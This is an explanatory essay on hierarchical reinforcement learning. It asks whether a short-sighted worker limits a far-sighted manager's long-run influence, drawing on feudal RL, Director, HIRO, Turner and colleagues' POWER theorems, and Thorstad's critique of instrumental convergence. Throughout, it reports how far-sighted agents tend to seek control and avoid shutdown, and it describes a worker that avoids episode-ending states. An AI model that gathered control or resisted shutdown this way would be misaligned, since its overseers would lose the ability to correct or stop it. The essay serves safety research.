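# Does a short-sighted worker limit what a far-sighted manager can bring about in hierarchical reinforcement learning?

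## Managers, workers and the question about short-sighted executors

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system splits its decisions between levels that work on different timescales. In the common two-level design, a manager sets an intermediate target, a worker takes small actions towards it, and the manager then sets another. The manager learns from rewards that may lie far in the future. The worker can use a much shorter time horizon because it only has to reach the current target.

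This division raises the safety question of whether the worker's short view limits what the whole system can bring about in the long run. It might, because only the worker acts on the environment. But it might limit very little, because a worker that reaches any target it receives will also reach targets that gather resources and control for the manager to use later.

### Rewards, discounting and horizons

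Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of hierarchical methods, defines it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. In a maze, the state could be the agent's square, the actions four moves, and the reward 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise.

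Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 if it needs 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent "completely myopic". He also interprets discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 1 − 1/T then acts as if it had about T steps left, so its effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. The horizon in clock time depends on the length of a step. If each step takes a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds.

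The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. A reward at that distance has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter definition, the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. For ordinary discounting, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. With ε at 5 per cent, it is roughly three times the rule of thumb.

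| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Steps that hold 95% of the weight | Present worth of a reward of 1 due in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 59 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.90 |

Changing only the discount factor γ can change what an agent does, and not always in the direction one would expect. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent chooses once between two branches. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays nothing, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range the agent goes left because discounting shrinks the 50 too much. Within it the agent goes right because the gain still counts for a lot and the loss, one step later, counts for less. Above it the agent goes left again because the loss cancels too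 much of the gain. A very short-sighted agent and a very far-sighted one can therefore make the same choice for different reasons.

### The two-level loop

A flat agent, which has a single policy and no levels, has to connect each small action to rewards that may arrive hundreds of steps later. A hierarchical agent splits this problem between a manager and a worker. The manager observes the state and picks a subgoal, which is either a state to reach or a direction in which the state should change. For the next k steps, the worker takes primitive actions, which are those the environment accepts directly, such as a single move or a motor command. The worker earns reward for reaching or approaching the subgoal. The manager then observes the new state and picks again. With k = 10, the manager makes only 100 decisions in an episode of 1,000 steps.

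The worker is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which means its action depends on both the state s and a goal g. In Murphy's account, the simplest reward for such a policy is 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. Because the goal is an input, one trained worker can pursue many goals, and the manager steers it by changing g.

The two levels learn from different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* describes the simplest version, in which the upper level receives its reward from the environment and must reward the lower level for satisfying a command, even if the environment gives no reward as a result. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) implemented the same design with neural networks in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Robotics research still uses it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous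 Mobile Robots* (2025) describes the worker as handling short-term goals and the manager as handling long-term goals.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

Dayan and Hinton (1992) gave the design its classic form in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. (The paper is in the 1992 NIPS volume, but later authors often date it to 1993.) They modelled the design on a feudal fiefdom, in which everyone has complete power over those directly below and answers to someone above. The hierarchy can have many levels. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards or punishes it, and only the lowest level acts in the world.

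One of the structure's two rules, reward hiding, requires a manager to reward the level below for doing what it ordered, whether or not the order served any higher purpose. A sub-manager that reaches its subgoal earns its reward even if the manager chose badly, and one that misses it earns nothing, even if its actions happened to achieve what the manager wanted. Dayan and Hinton wrote that lower levels "should just learn to obey their managers". Rewarding obedience lets the lower levels become skilled before the system has reached its top-level goal even once.

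The other rule, information hiding, keeps each level at its own degree of detail. A sub-manager does not receive the task its manager is trying to satisfy, and higher levels do not observe how lower levels carried out a command. A manager needs only the condition for counting a task as done and some measure of what it took to complete.

Dayan and Hinton tried the scheme on a 32-by-32 maze, which they divided into quarters, then quarters of quarters, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or a search for the goal inside the current one. Control returned to the manager when the agent entered a new region, so there was no fixed k. They compared the system with standard Q-learning, a flat method that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. The feudal system started more slowly because it wasted many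 actions on commands that were impossible or out of place. It then learned the way to the goal much faster, and the pattern was similar after they moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either system and asked readers to interpret the curves with care, so the size of the advantage should not carry much weight.

The skills the lower levels learned matter more for the question about short-sighted workers. The flat learner's knowledge centred on one target, whereas the feudal system could efficiently make any large-scale move, including moves not needed for the current goal, such as going east from one quarter of the maze to the next. The drawback of this generality is that every sub-manager must learn to carry out every task its manager could set, whether or not the task is useful. Dayan and Hinton therefore thought the design most useful in environments where the tasks change.

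Researchers want hierarchy for more than solving mazes, and Klissarov and colleagues group the main reasons under three headings. Exploration becomes more efficient when an agent commits to a course of behaviour for a while, or heads for a milestone, instead of choosing each small action afresh. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions produced a late result, gets easier when there are a few large decisions to examine instead of thousands of small ones. Skills also transfer between tasks, so a robot that has learned to open doors for one task can open them for another. In *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2024), Carvalho, Melo and Santos present their theoretical results as support for using hierarchies.

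Hierarchy also has drawbacks. A fixed set of skills may rule out the best behaviour in a Markov decision process, which a flat policy can always represent. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a rigid door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door because the door needs an unusual push and jiggle. Finding a good hierarchy can also take more experience and computation than solving the task directly. People accept these drawbacks largely because hierarchy makes long tasks tractable, which is also why its long-run effects deserve attention.

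### The safety hope and the pass-through argument

The hope for safety rests on the fact that some subgoals lead to rewards only later. In a video game from Klissarov and colleagues, a key opens the door to further levels. The key brings no reward in itself, so an agent learns to fetch it only if its training gives weight to the rewards behind the door. If those rewards are 200 steps away and the agent's γ is 0.95, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.00004 now. Left to itself, such an agent has practically no reason to fetch the key. It also has practically no reason to hoard fuel or prevent its own shutdown for the sake of much later rewards.

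Suppose the worker at the bottom of a hierarchy is a short-sighted agent of this kind. The far-sighted manager can issue commands, but only the worker acts on the environment, and its objective covers only the next few steps. Reward hiding and information hiding seem to help, since the worker receives neither the environment's reward nor the manager's reasons. On this view, a designer could get the performance of a long-horizon planner while the part that acts stays short-sighted, and the whole system might inherit some of the worker's indifference to the distant future.

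The pass-through argument denies that the system inherits it. The argument has four premises.

1. A far-sighted manager tends to favour subgoals that gather resources and control. Keys, fuel and open routes are useful for many later purposes, so training on long-run reward should often favour getting them early. Hinton, the co-author of the feudal paper, has made an informal version of this claim about AI in general. At a conference in August 2025, as Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reported, he predicted that smart systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. MIT Sloan quotes his reason for the latter: "it helps you achieve other goals". Those were spoken forecasts about AI at large, and he was not describing experiments on trained managers.

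2. The manager can cut a long plan into commands short enough for the worker. Fetching the key might become "reach the corridor", "enter the storeroom" and "pick up the key", each within the worker's range. Klissarov and colleagues note that hundreds of primitive steps may reduce to a handful of decisions at the higher level.

3. The worker carries out a command whatever it is for. Under reward hiding its reward depends on reaching the subgoal, and the purpose of the subgoal does not enter into it. "Enter the storeroom" earns the same reward whether the manager wants the key or only a way through to the exit.

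4. Nothing else about the worker's short horizon stops the plan. This premise is needed because a short horizon might interfere by some other path. A worker with no stake in what follows its command might, for example, reach the storeroom in a way that jams the door and spoils the next command. The premise does not rule out such accidents, but it does hold that they are not enough to keep the manager from its distant aim.

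If all four premises are true, the worker pursues a subgoal that gathers resources as it would any other, and its myopia does not limit the manager's long-run influence. A clumsy worker would still hold the manager back in that case, but a short horizon alone would not. The argument needs all four premises, so if any one is false, the worker's myopia might still limit the manager and make the system safer. The premises are discussed in order below, after the different meanings of "short-sighted".

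## What it means for a worker to be short-sighted

The safety hope and the pass-through argument both depend on the worker having a short horizon, which can mean at least five things. The manager may replace the worker's command after a few steps. The worker may discount later rewards steeply. Its reward may depend only on the subgoal. Its training may leave out everything that happens after the command ends. Or the trained network may pick its actions without computing anything about distant events. A designer can build in one of these properties without the others, and the best-known systems have only some of them.

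### What the worker's training adds up

All of these properties except the last show up in one formula. Suppose the manager has just issued a goal g for a command of k steps. Training pushes the worker towards actions that raise

J = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + L

where r₁ to rₖ are the worker's rewards during the command and L is whatever its training counts afterwards.

A small command length k does not by itself make the worker short-sighted, because L can still count reward for g long after the manager has switched to another goal.

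For an eight-step command, a discount factor γ of about 0.69 puts 95 per cent of the total weight on rewards received during the command. At 0.99, a common setting, only 8 per cent of the weight falls on those rewards.

A subgoal-only reward restricts what the r terms measure but doesn't affect how far ahead they extend. If a worker with a γ of 0.999 earns reward for every step it spends in the storeroom, its return depends substantially on the next thousand steps, even though only time in the storeroom earns reward.

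The remaining term, L, depends heavily on the details of the training code. Engineers often cut a worker's training trajectories at the end of each command. This makes the worker indifferent to everything later only if they also treat the cut as the end of the episode, which sets L to zero. Otherwise, they usually add an estimate from a critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward from a given state. Then L = γᵏV(sₖ, g), where V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come if g stays in force.

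Suppose a storeroom is 12 steps away, a command lasts 8 steps, and the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. If L is zero, anything the worker does in those 8 steps scores 0, so it has no reason to set out. With an accurate critic and γ at 0.99, walking towards the door scores about 0.9. If the worker instead received a small reward for each step nearer, it would set out even with L at zero, but it would still have no reason to take a detour whose benefit comes only after the eighth step.

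A worker is "strictly myopic" here if L is zero, so its objective includes nothing that happens after the command ends. It is merely shorter-sighted if its objective includes later events but the weight on them fades sooner than in the manager's objective.

### Feudal networks

In the feudal networks of Vezhnevets and colleagues, the usual example of a far-sighted manager with a short-sighted worker, the worker is less short-sighted than that description suggests.

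The two levels share a perception module that turns each screen image into a list of features. The manager uses these features to compute its own description of the state, a vector s, and outputs a goal g, a direction in the same space. Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to target states because they thought a worker could more reliably move the state in a given direction than reach an arbitrary state. The manager outputs a new goal at every step, and the system sums the last c = 10 goals before passing the result to the worker. The summed goal therefore changes gradually, whereas the standard loop switches goals every k steps.

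The manager learns by the update

∇gₜ = Aₜ ∇_θ cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ(θ))

Here θ stands for the manager's adjustable parameters, and cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Aₜ is the return from step t onwards minus the return the manager's critic predicted. The update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved over the ten steps after t if the return beat the prediction, and away from that direction if the return fell short. Because the return includes rewards far beyond those ten steps, the update can credit a goal that covers a very short movement with rewards that arrive hundreds of steps later.

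Nothing in the update checks whether the worker obeyed. Vezhnevets and colleagues justified this by assuming that the worker's movements would cluster around the direction of the goal, and they gave the worker a reward that helps make the assumption true:

rₜᴵ = (1/c) Σᵢ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

At each step, this measure averages ten scores, one for each of the last ten steps. Each score is based on how closely the direction of movement since that step matches the goal the manager issued then. A movement exactly along the goal scores 1 and a movement 45 degrees off scores 0.71, whatever the distance.

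The worker in feudal networks maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is the return from the environment, Rᴵ is the return from following goals, and α is a weight. Its objective is therefore broader than that of a worker rewarded only for following goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues drew α at random between 0 and 1 for each training run, so the environment return always had at least as much nominal weight as the goal return. The real balance also depends on how often each reward arrives, and in some games points are rare. They described this mixed objective as a softer version of Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding. They also tried the strict version, in which the worker learns from the goal reward alone. It did better than the other altered versions in that comparison but worse than the full system, so they concluded that exposure to the environment's reward helps the worker.

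This worker's own reward therefore depends on the score, and its horizon is fairly long. Vezhnevets and colleagues set γ at 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare and traps are common. These values give effective horizons of about 100 and 1,000 decisions, with each decision lasting four frames. The flat agent they used for comparison also had a γ of 0.99, so the worker's horizon was as long as the flat agent's and was short only compared with the manager's.

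On the other Atari games, the worker's γ was 0.95, which gives a horizon of about 20 decisions, and the manager's was either 0.95 or 0.99. The best agent on one of these games, Frostbite, used 0.95 at both levels, so its manager discounted as steeply as its worker. The training trajectories lasted up to 400 decisions, forty times c, and nothing in them marked the end of a command.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also set c to 1, so that the manager learned from the direction of a single step. Performance fell, but by less than with most of their other changes. A manager can evidently learn useful goals from very short movements as long as its return covers a long future, which is another reason not to judge a system's foresight by the length of its commands.

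### Director

Director, the system in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022), comes much closer to Dayan and Hinton's rule. Hafner and colleagues complained that feudal networks give task reward to the worker, which makes it unclear what the manager contributes. The complaint is fair, and it matters for safety as well as performance, because long-run success in such a system could come from either level.

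Director learns a world model, which is a network that compresses camera images into a vector of 1,024 numbers and predicts how the vector will change after each action. Both levels then learn from trajectories of 16 steps that the model generates. Every K = 8 steps the manager picks a compact code, and a decoder turns the code into a full state vector g for the worker to match. The manager's objective combines the task reward with a smaller bonus for novel states. The worker earns

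r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m is the larger of the lengths of g and s

The worker's reward equals 1 when the state s matches the goal g, and 0.5 when s points in the same direction as g but is half as long. In the standard version the worker receives no other reward, so success at the task does not directly affect what it receives.

Hafner and colleagues cut the worker's trajectories into pieces of eight steps, one for each goal. The worker is still not strictly myopic, because its critic estimates the goal reward that would follow the eighth step if the goal stayed the same. They included this estimate so that the worker could learn to reach faraway goals. In the notation above, L is γ⁸V(s₈, g). With γ at 0.99, rewards after the manager's next choice carry about 92 per cent of the weight in the worker's objective.

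Director's worker learns to act as though its current goal will stand indefinitely. The future that its critic estimates usually doesn't happen, because the manager can pick a different goal after eight steps. The worker doesn't consider the task or the next goal, but it does consider time beyond the current goal's eight steps.

In the ant mazes, a simulated four-legged robot has to find a target using a camera on its body. The robot acts 50 times a second, and an episode lasts 3,000 steps, or one minute.

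| Span in Director's ant mazes | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One command | 8 | 0.16 seconds |
| Worker's effective horizon | 100 | 2 seconds |
| Manager's effective horizon | 800 | 16 seconds |
| Episode | 3,000 | 60 seconds |

Hafner and colleagues list a single discount factor of 0.99 for the whole system. The manager still looks eight times further ahead than the worker, because it discounts once per command and each command lasts eight steps. Comparing only the discount factors of the two levels would miss this difference.

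In practice, the worker could also reach goals that took longer than a single command lasted. The manager often learned to choose the most distant goals the worker could achieve, and in one of the mazes it used fewer intermediate goals as the worker improved. Director learned to reach the target in all four mazes, while the flat agent did so only in the smallest. The hierarchy doesn't fully explain this success, since Director also needed the manager's novelty bonus. But the worker received no task reward in these runs, so the result can't be explained by the worker pursuing that reward itself.

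Hafner and colleagues also trained a variant whose worker earned task reward at half the weight of goal reward. This closed the remaining gap to the flat agent on standard benchmarks. Feudal networks and Director both performed better when the worker received some task reward, so a designer who wants the highest score has a reason to include it. A designer whose safety case depends on a subgoal-only reward would have to resist that incentive.

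### Goals without deadlines

Other designs let the worker look past its command without cutting the trajectories at all. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIRO, in which a goal is a desired change in the robot's position and posture. At each step the worker earns minus the distance that remains between its state and the target. It learns from single steps in a store of past experience, and for each one it moves its estimate of an action's value towards

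r + γQ(s′, g′)

where Q is the estimated value of acting from the next state s′, and g′ is the old goal restated relative to s′, so that it still points at the same target. The same rule covers the last step of a command, when the manager is about to choose a new goal. HIRO's worker therefore values the future much as Director's does, as if nobody would ever change its goal. Both levels have a γ of 0.99, and the manager again applies it once per command. But a step in HIRO's tasks lasts a tenth of a second, so the worker's effective horizon is ten seconds, five times that of Director's worker in the ant mazes.

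*S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) continues the pattern. It changes how the manager learns, rewarding it for choosing subgoals with predictable outcomes, but keeps a worker that earns reward for closing the distance to its target. Its pseudocode marks only the end of the episode as terminal, not the end of a command. In a maze test of command lengths of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, the agent finished fastest with 10, and learning became unstable at 50 and above. In work like this, engineers tune the command length, k, for stable learning, and one can infer little from its value about how far ahead the worker looks.

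An open-ended future can also give the worker unintended incentives. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a worker that is rewarded only for its goal but can tell which states end the episode. If the reward is a penalty for distance from the goal, ending the episode stops the penalties, so the worker may head for an ending that is easier to reach than its goal. If the reward is positive and grows near the goal, ending the episode stops the rewards. In that case, they found that the worker avoided states that end the episode, and mostly did so even when such a state was its goal.

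This qualifies the safety hope, because a worker that earns reward at every step may have an incentive to avoid a nearby ending, even if it gives no weight to much later rewards. Rewarding it only for the subgoal doesn't remove that incentive. The effect in these experiments was a crude by-product of the reward's sign and is not evidence about elaborate resistance to shutdown. But it does show that a worker rewarded only for the subgoal is not necessarily indifferent to everything else.

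Schiewer and colleagues dealt with the problem by hiding the environment's end signals from the worker and ending its training runs when it reached the goal. This also discouraged the worker from jittering around the goal to keep collecting reward. Their worker comes nearest to strict myopia, because nothing that happens after it reaches its goal counts. But its training runs end when it reaches the goal, not when the command runs out, so it can still gain by heading for a goal that it will reach only after the command has run out. The full system did not beat standard methods on final returns, so it is weak evidence that such a worker can support a strong manager.

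### What the trained network computes

Even a strictly myopic objective would not determine how the trained network works internally. Training favours networks that score well on J in the situations encountered during training, and very different computations can produce the same score.

A worker has access to plenty of information about the distant future. In feudal networks, it shares its perception module with a manager whose rewards may be a thousand decisions away, and it has a memory that can carry information from one command to the next. Director's worker reads the state of a world model that has also learned to predict task reward. If L is zero and the reward covers only the subgoal, training doesn't encourage the worker to use this information for later ends, but it discourages this only if the behaviour lowers the worker's reward before the command ends. It is reasonable to expect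 a strictly myopic objective to produce short-sighted reasoning, because long-range computation would be useless to the worker, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

Vezhnevets and colleagues gave their trained worker a single goal for 200 steps, with c set to ten, and recorded where it went. Different goals produced different and fairly consistent paths, so the worker could clearly keep up a course of behaviour for much longer than c. But a simple reflex to keep moving in the indicated direction would produce much the same paths, so the test doesn't show whether the worker was planning.

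A better test would offer the worker two routes that earn the same goal reward within the command, one of which leaves the system in a better position afterwards. A worker that ignores what happens after the command should not systematically prefer that route. The test would need many different situations, because agents with very different horizons can make the same choice in any one of them, as the two-branch example showed. The usual measures for these systems (scores, success rates and maps of paths) can't show whether a worker is short-sighted.

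### Which workers are strictly myopic

| Design | Command length | Worker's γ | Reward only for the subgoal? | Training ends with the command? | Short-sighted reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal networks (Vezhnevets and colleagues) | New goal every step, last 10 pooled | 0.99 on Montezuma's Revenge, 0.95 on other Atari games | No, environment reward as well | No | Not established |
| HIRO (Nachum and colleagues) | Fixed number of steps | 0.99 | Yes | No | Not established |
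| Director (Hafner and colleagues) | 8 steps | 0.99 | Yes, except in one variant | Trajectories do, but the critic adds later goal reward | Not established |
| Hierarchical world models (Schiewer and colleagues) | Fixed number of steps | Fixed, below 1 | Yes | No, it ends at the goal | Not established |
| S3 (Srivastava and Jerath) | 10 steps | No value stated | Yes | No | Not established |

None of the five workers is strictly myopic. The worker in feudal networks is the least myopic, because its objective directly includes the game score up to about 100 decisions ahead. The objectives of the workers in HIRO, Director and S3 include neither the task nor later commands, but these workers learn to value progress towards the current goal beyond the point at which the manager may replace it. The worker of Schiewer and colleagues is more myopic still, because its objective stops once it has reached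 the goal.

A designer could easily make a worker strictly myopic by rewarding it only for the subgoal and treating the last step of every command as the end of the episode. The worker would then need the number of remaining steps as an input, because the best action with one step left may differ from the best with eight. Director's worker receives only the state and the goal. The manager would also have to choose goals towards which the worker could make rewarding progress within k steps. Designers have had little reason to accept these restrictions, because a critic lets the worker account for rewards more than k steps away with almost no extra computation.

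This affects how well the existing experiments test the pass-through argument's second premise, which concerns cutting a long plan into short commands. The workers in these systems make that cutting easier than strictly myopic workers would, because they can head for a target several commands away. Success with such workers is good evidence about shorter-sighted workers but weaker evidence about strictly myopic ones, whose managers would have to do all the cutting themselves.

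## What long-run influence is, and why a far-sighted policy tends to gather it

The pass-through argument's first premise is that a far-sighted manager tends to favour subgoals that gather resources and control. Testing this premise requires a definition of control that applies to both a maze and a building full of locked rooms. Long-run influence here means the range of distant future states that a system can bring about and tends to bring about. A system may not tend to bring about every state it can. A robot that carries every key in the building can enter any room, but it will enter none if it has learned to wait by the front door.

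### The influence of the whole system

Influence differs from reward. An agent stuck in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step may be getting as much reward as it can, but nothing it does will change what happens next. An agent that has just picked up a key may have received no reward yet, but it can now reach another level.

Influence also differs from intention. If a worker picks up the key only because that was its command, the system gains the same options as it would if the worker's network represented what the key was for.

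The influence that matters for safety is therefore that of the manager and worker together. The worker's objective may ignore everything beyond the next few steps, but the worker's actions still affect which states are reachable a thousand steps later, and the manager can exploit those effects. Measuring the worker alone under one fixed command would miss most of this influence, because a series of different commands can take the system to states that no single command would reach.

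An older measure of control is information-theoretic empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the state it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world with discrete states, it is the logarithm of the number of observably different states the agent can reach in n steps, so eight such states give three bits. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that someone has to pick n. In one of their small environments, empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows. They also give two environments that have equal empowerment at every n but differ in how much control the agent has over the whole path, because it can choose a midway state and a final state independently in only one of them. The choice of n matters a great deal in a hierarchical system, because setting n to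 the command length would measure what one command can achieve and leave out what a series of commands can.

### POWER and the discount factor

Turner and colleagues proposed a measure of their own, which they write in capitals to separate it from the everyday word. The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, and V* is the highest discounted return an agent with that reward function could get from s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front makes the total roughly an average reward per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high POWER if an agent there could do well at many different tasks.

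Turner and colleagues work the formula through for three states, with each state's reward an independent random draw between 0 and 1.

The first is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The agent receives the same reward forever, and the average reward drawn is 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2.

From the second state, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbour and stay there. It picks the state with the higher reward. The larger of two random rewards averages 2/3, so the second state's POWER is 2/3.

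The third state, call it A, also has a neighbour, B, but B leads only back to A. If A pays more, the agent stays in A. If B pays more, the agent can do no better than alternate. Either way it receives the larger of the two rewards on every odd-numbered step and A's own reward on every even-numbered step. The averages are 2/3 and 1/2, and each even step has γ times the weight of the odd step before it, which gives

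POWER(A, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

| γ | Terminal state | Two futures, free choice | Better future only every other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as a limit) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.611 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.585 |
| 1 (as a limit) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.583 |

At γ = 0 the second and third states have the same POWER, 2/3, because each offers two choices for the next step and nothing later counts. As γ rises, the third state's POWER falls to 7/12 while the second's stays at 2/3. A far-sighted agent therefore has a basis for ranking the two states that an agent counting only the next step lacks.

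Most of the gap is already there at γ = 0.5, because the restriction takes effect on the second step. Differences further in the future need a longer horizon. Suppose one corridor leads to the terminal state and another to the freely chosen pair, each corridor is d steps long, and every state along them also has a random reward. The POWER at the two entrances then differs by γᵈ/6. With d at 200, the gap is about 0.14 for an agent with a γ of 0.999 and 0.02 at 0.99, but only 0.000006 at 0.95. A perfect optimiser would still act on the smallest of these gaps if the two corridors gave exactly the same reward. But that gap would have almost no effect on a trained policy, and any small difference in reward between the corridors would outweigh it.

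POWER also depends on what the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.001 when γ is 0.999. If a far-sighted robot can pick up a key and put it down at will, holding the key adds almost nothing to its POWER, because it could pick the key up a moment later. Large differences in POWER for a far-sighted agent come from choices it can't quickly reverse, such as letting a door lock behind it or allowing someone to switch it off.

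The formula assumes optimal play, which can give odd results. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent with an astronomical number of actions. Going left leads to a choice between two final states that are equally easy to find. Going right leads to a choice among three, but only one action reaches each of the first two, and all the other actions lead to the third. With uniform rewards and γ at 1, the right has a POWER of 3/4 and the left 2/3. An agent that will never find the two rare actions gets only 1/2 on the right, so the left gives it more usable power. They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent actually knows. This version suits a hierarchical system better, because the available policies are those that the manager's commands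 and the worker's skills can together produce.

### Why most reward functions favour open options

POWER measures capacity. The premise also needs a tendency, and Turner and colleagues' theorems are the best-known attempt to prove one.

Their main example has an agent at a starting point with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a terminal state. Another leads to a room on the left with two connected states, one of which the agent can't stay in. The last leads to a room on the right, also with two connected states, where the agent can stay in either. If a reward function makes the left room the best destination, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes the right room the best. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, and no two share a partner, so at least as many favour the right. The same swap doesn't always turn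 a reward function that favours the right into one that favours the left, because the agent can stay in both states on the right but only one on the left.

The general result compares sets of possible futures instead of rooms. Each future is the visit distribution that a policy produces, which lists how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted. One set "contains a copy" of another if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. Turner and colleagues group together all the reward functions that use the same rewards and differ only in which state gets which. In every such group, at least as many reward functions give the set containing the copy more POWER than the other set as give it less. If the agent can enter either set only by choosing it at the outset, at least as many also make that set the optimal choice as make the other one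 optimal. In this literature, "most reward functions" refers to this kind of comparison, so it can include an even split.

The larger set can't lose the vote at any γ, but it can tie, and at γ = 0 it often does. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, an agent that counts only the next step is equally likely to prefer left, right or shutdown, because each leads to one state with a random reward. For uniform draws, the shares of reward functions that favour each exit are as follows.

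| Exit | γ = 0 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right room | 33% | 47% |
| Left room | 33% | 29% |
| Shutdown | 33% | 24% |

In this environment, far-sightedness therefore produces the tendency, and the number of states the agent can stay in determines how strong it is. Shutdown is still best for nearly a quarter of the reward functions because there are few alternatives. With a thousand other states to stay in, it would be best for at most about one in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state they could stay in forever, so they tend to avoid shutdown, from which they can reach no other state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid running into a ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring.

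Optimal policies do not always head for the state with more POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second state can reach only some of the final states that the first can. Yet going directly to the second is best for two thirds of reward functions, because it already leads to what the agent wants and the first would be a detour. Likewise, a manager may have no reason to fetch the key if its exit is already open.

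The theorems also concern keeping options open more than accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues prove results about larger sets of futures and about terminal states, but they explicitly call it a conjecture that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The proofs therefore support the first premise's claim about control better than its claim about resources.

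### How far the argument reaches

The theorems belong to a wider debate about instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final aims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power increases the chance of achieving many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

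Thorstad mainly disputes the third claim, which the pass-through argument doesn't need. The argument needs only a modest form of the second claim, that the manager favours gathering influence where doing so serves its reward. The bank example does count against a broader version of the premise. A manager that loses reward for every unit of fuel it burns or every door it forces may well not gather influence. But a manager trained on a single score will hold back in this way only if something in its training rewards it for doing so.

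Two of his objections concern the counting itself. In the first, he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of either room, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there. If a defender accepts this, the danger has an easy remedy. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so Dreamland is no more attractive than shutdown, but then the number of states no longer indicates what an agent will do.

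The second reply seems right, and it weakens the argument from counting. The number of states in an environment depends partly on how finely someone divides it, and engineers' rewards usually depend on a few features, such as the score or the distance to an exit. A thousand states with the same score count as one option for a manager trained on the score, so the argument should count only differences that affect the manager's reward.

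Thorstad's other objection is that an agent maximises its own reward function, not the rearranged versions of it. An agent that values shutdown at 3, the left-room states at 2 and the right-room states at 1 will shut down, even though swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would have sent it to the right. What most rearrangements favour matters only if training could easily have produced the rearranged values, and Thorstad finds that hard to assess. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others and that designers try to choose good reward functions, but they add that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to find.

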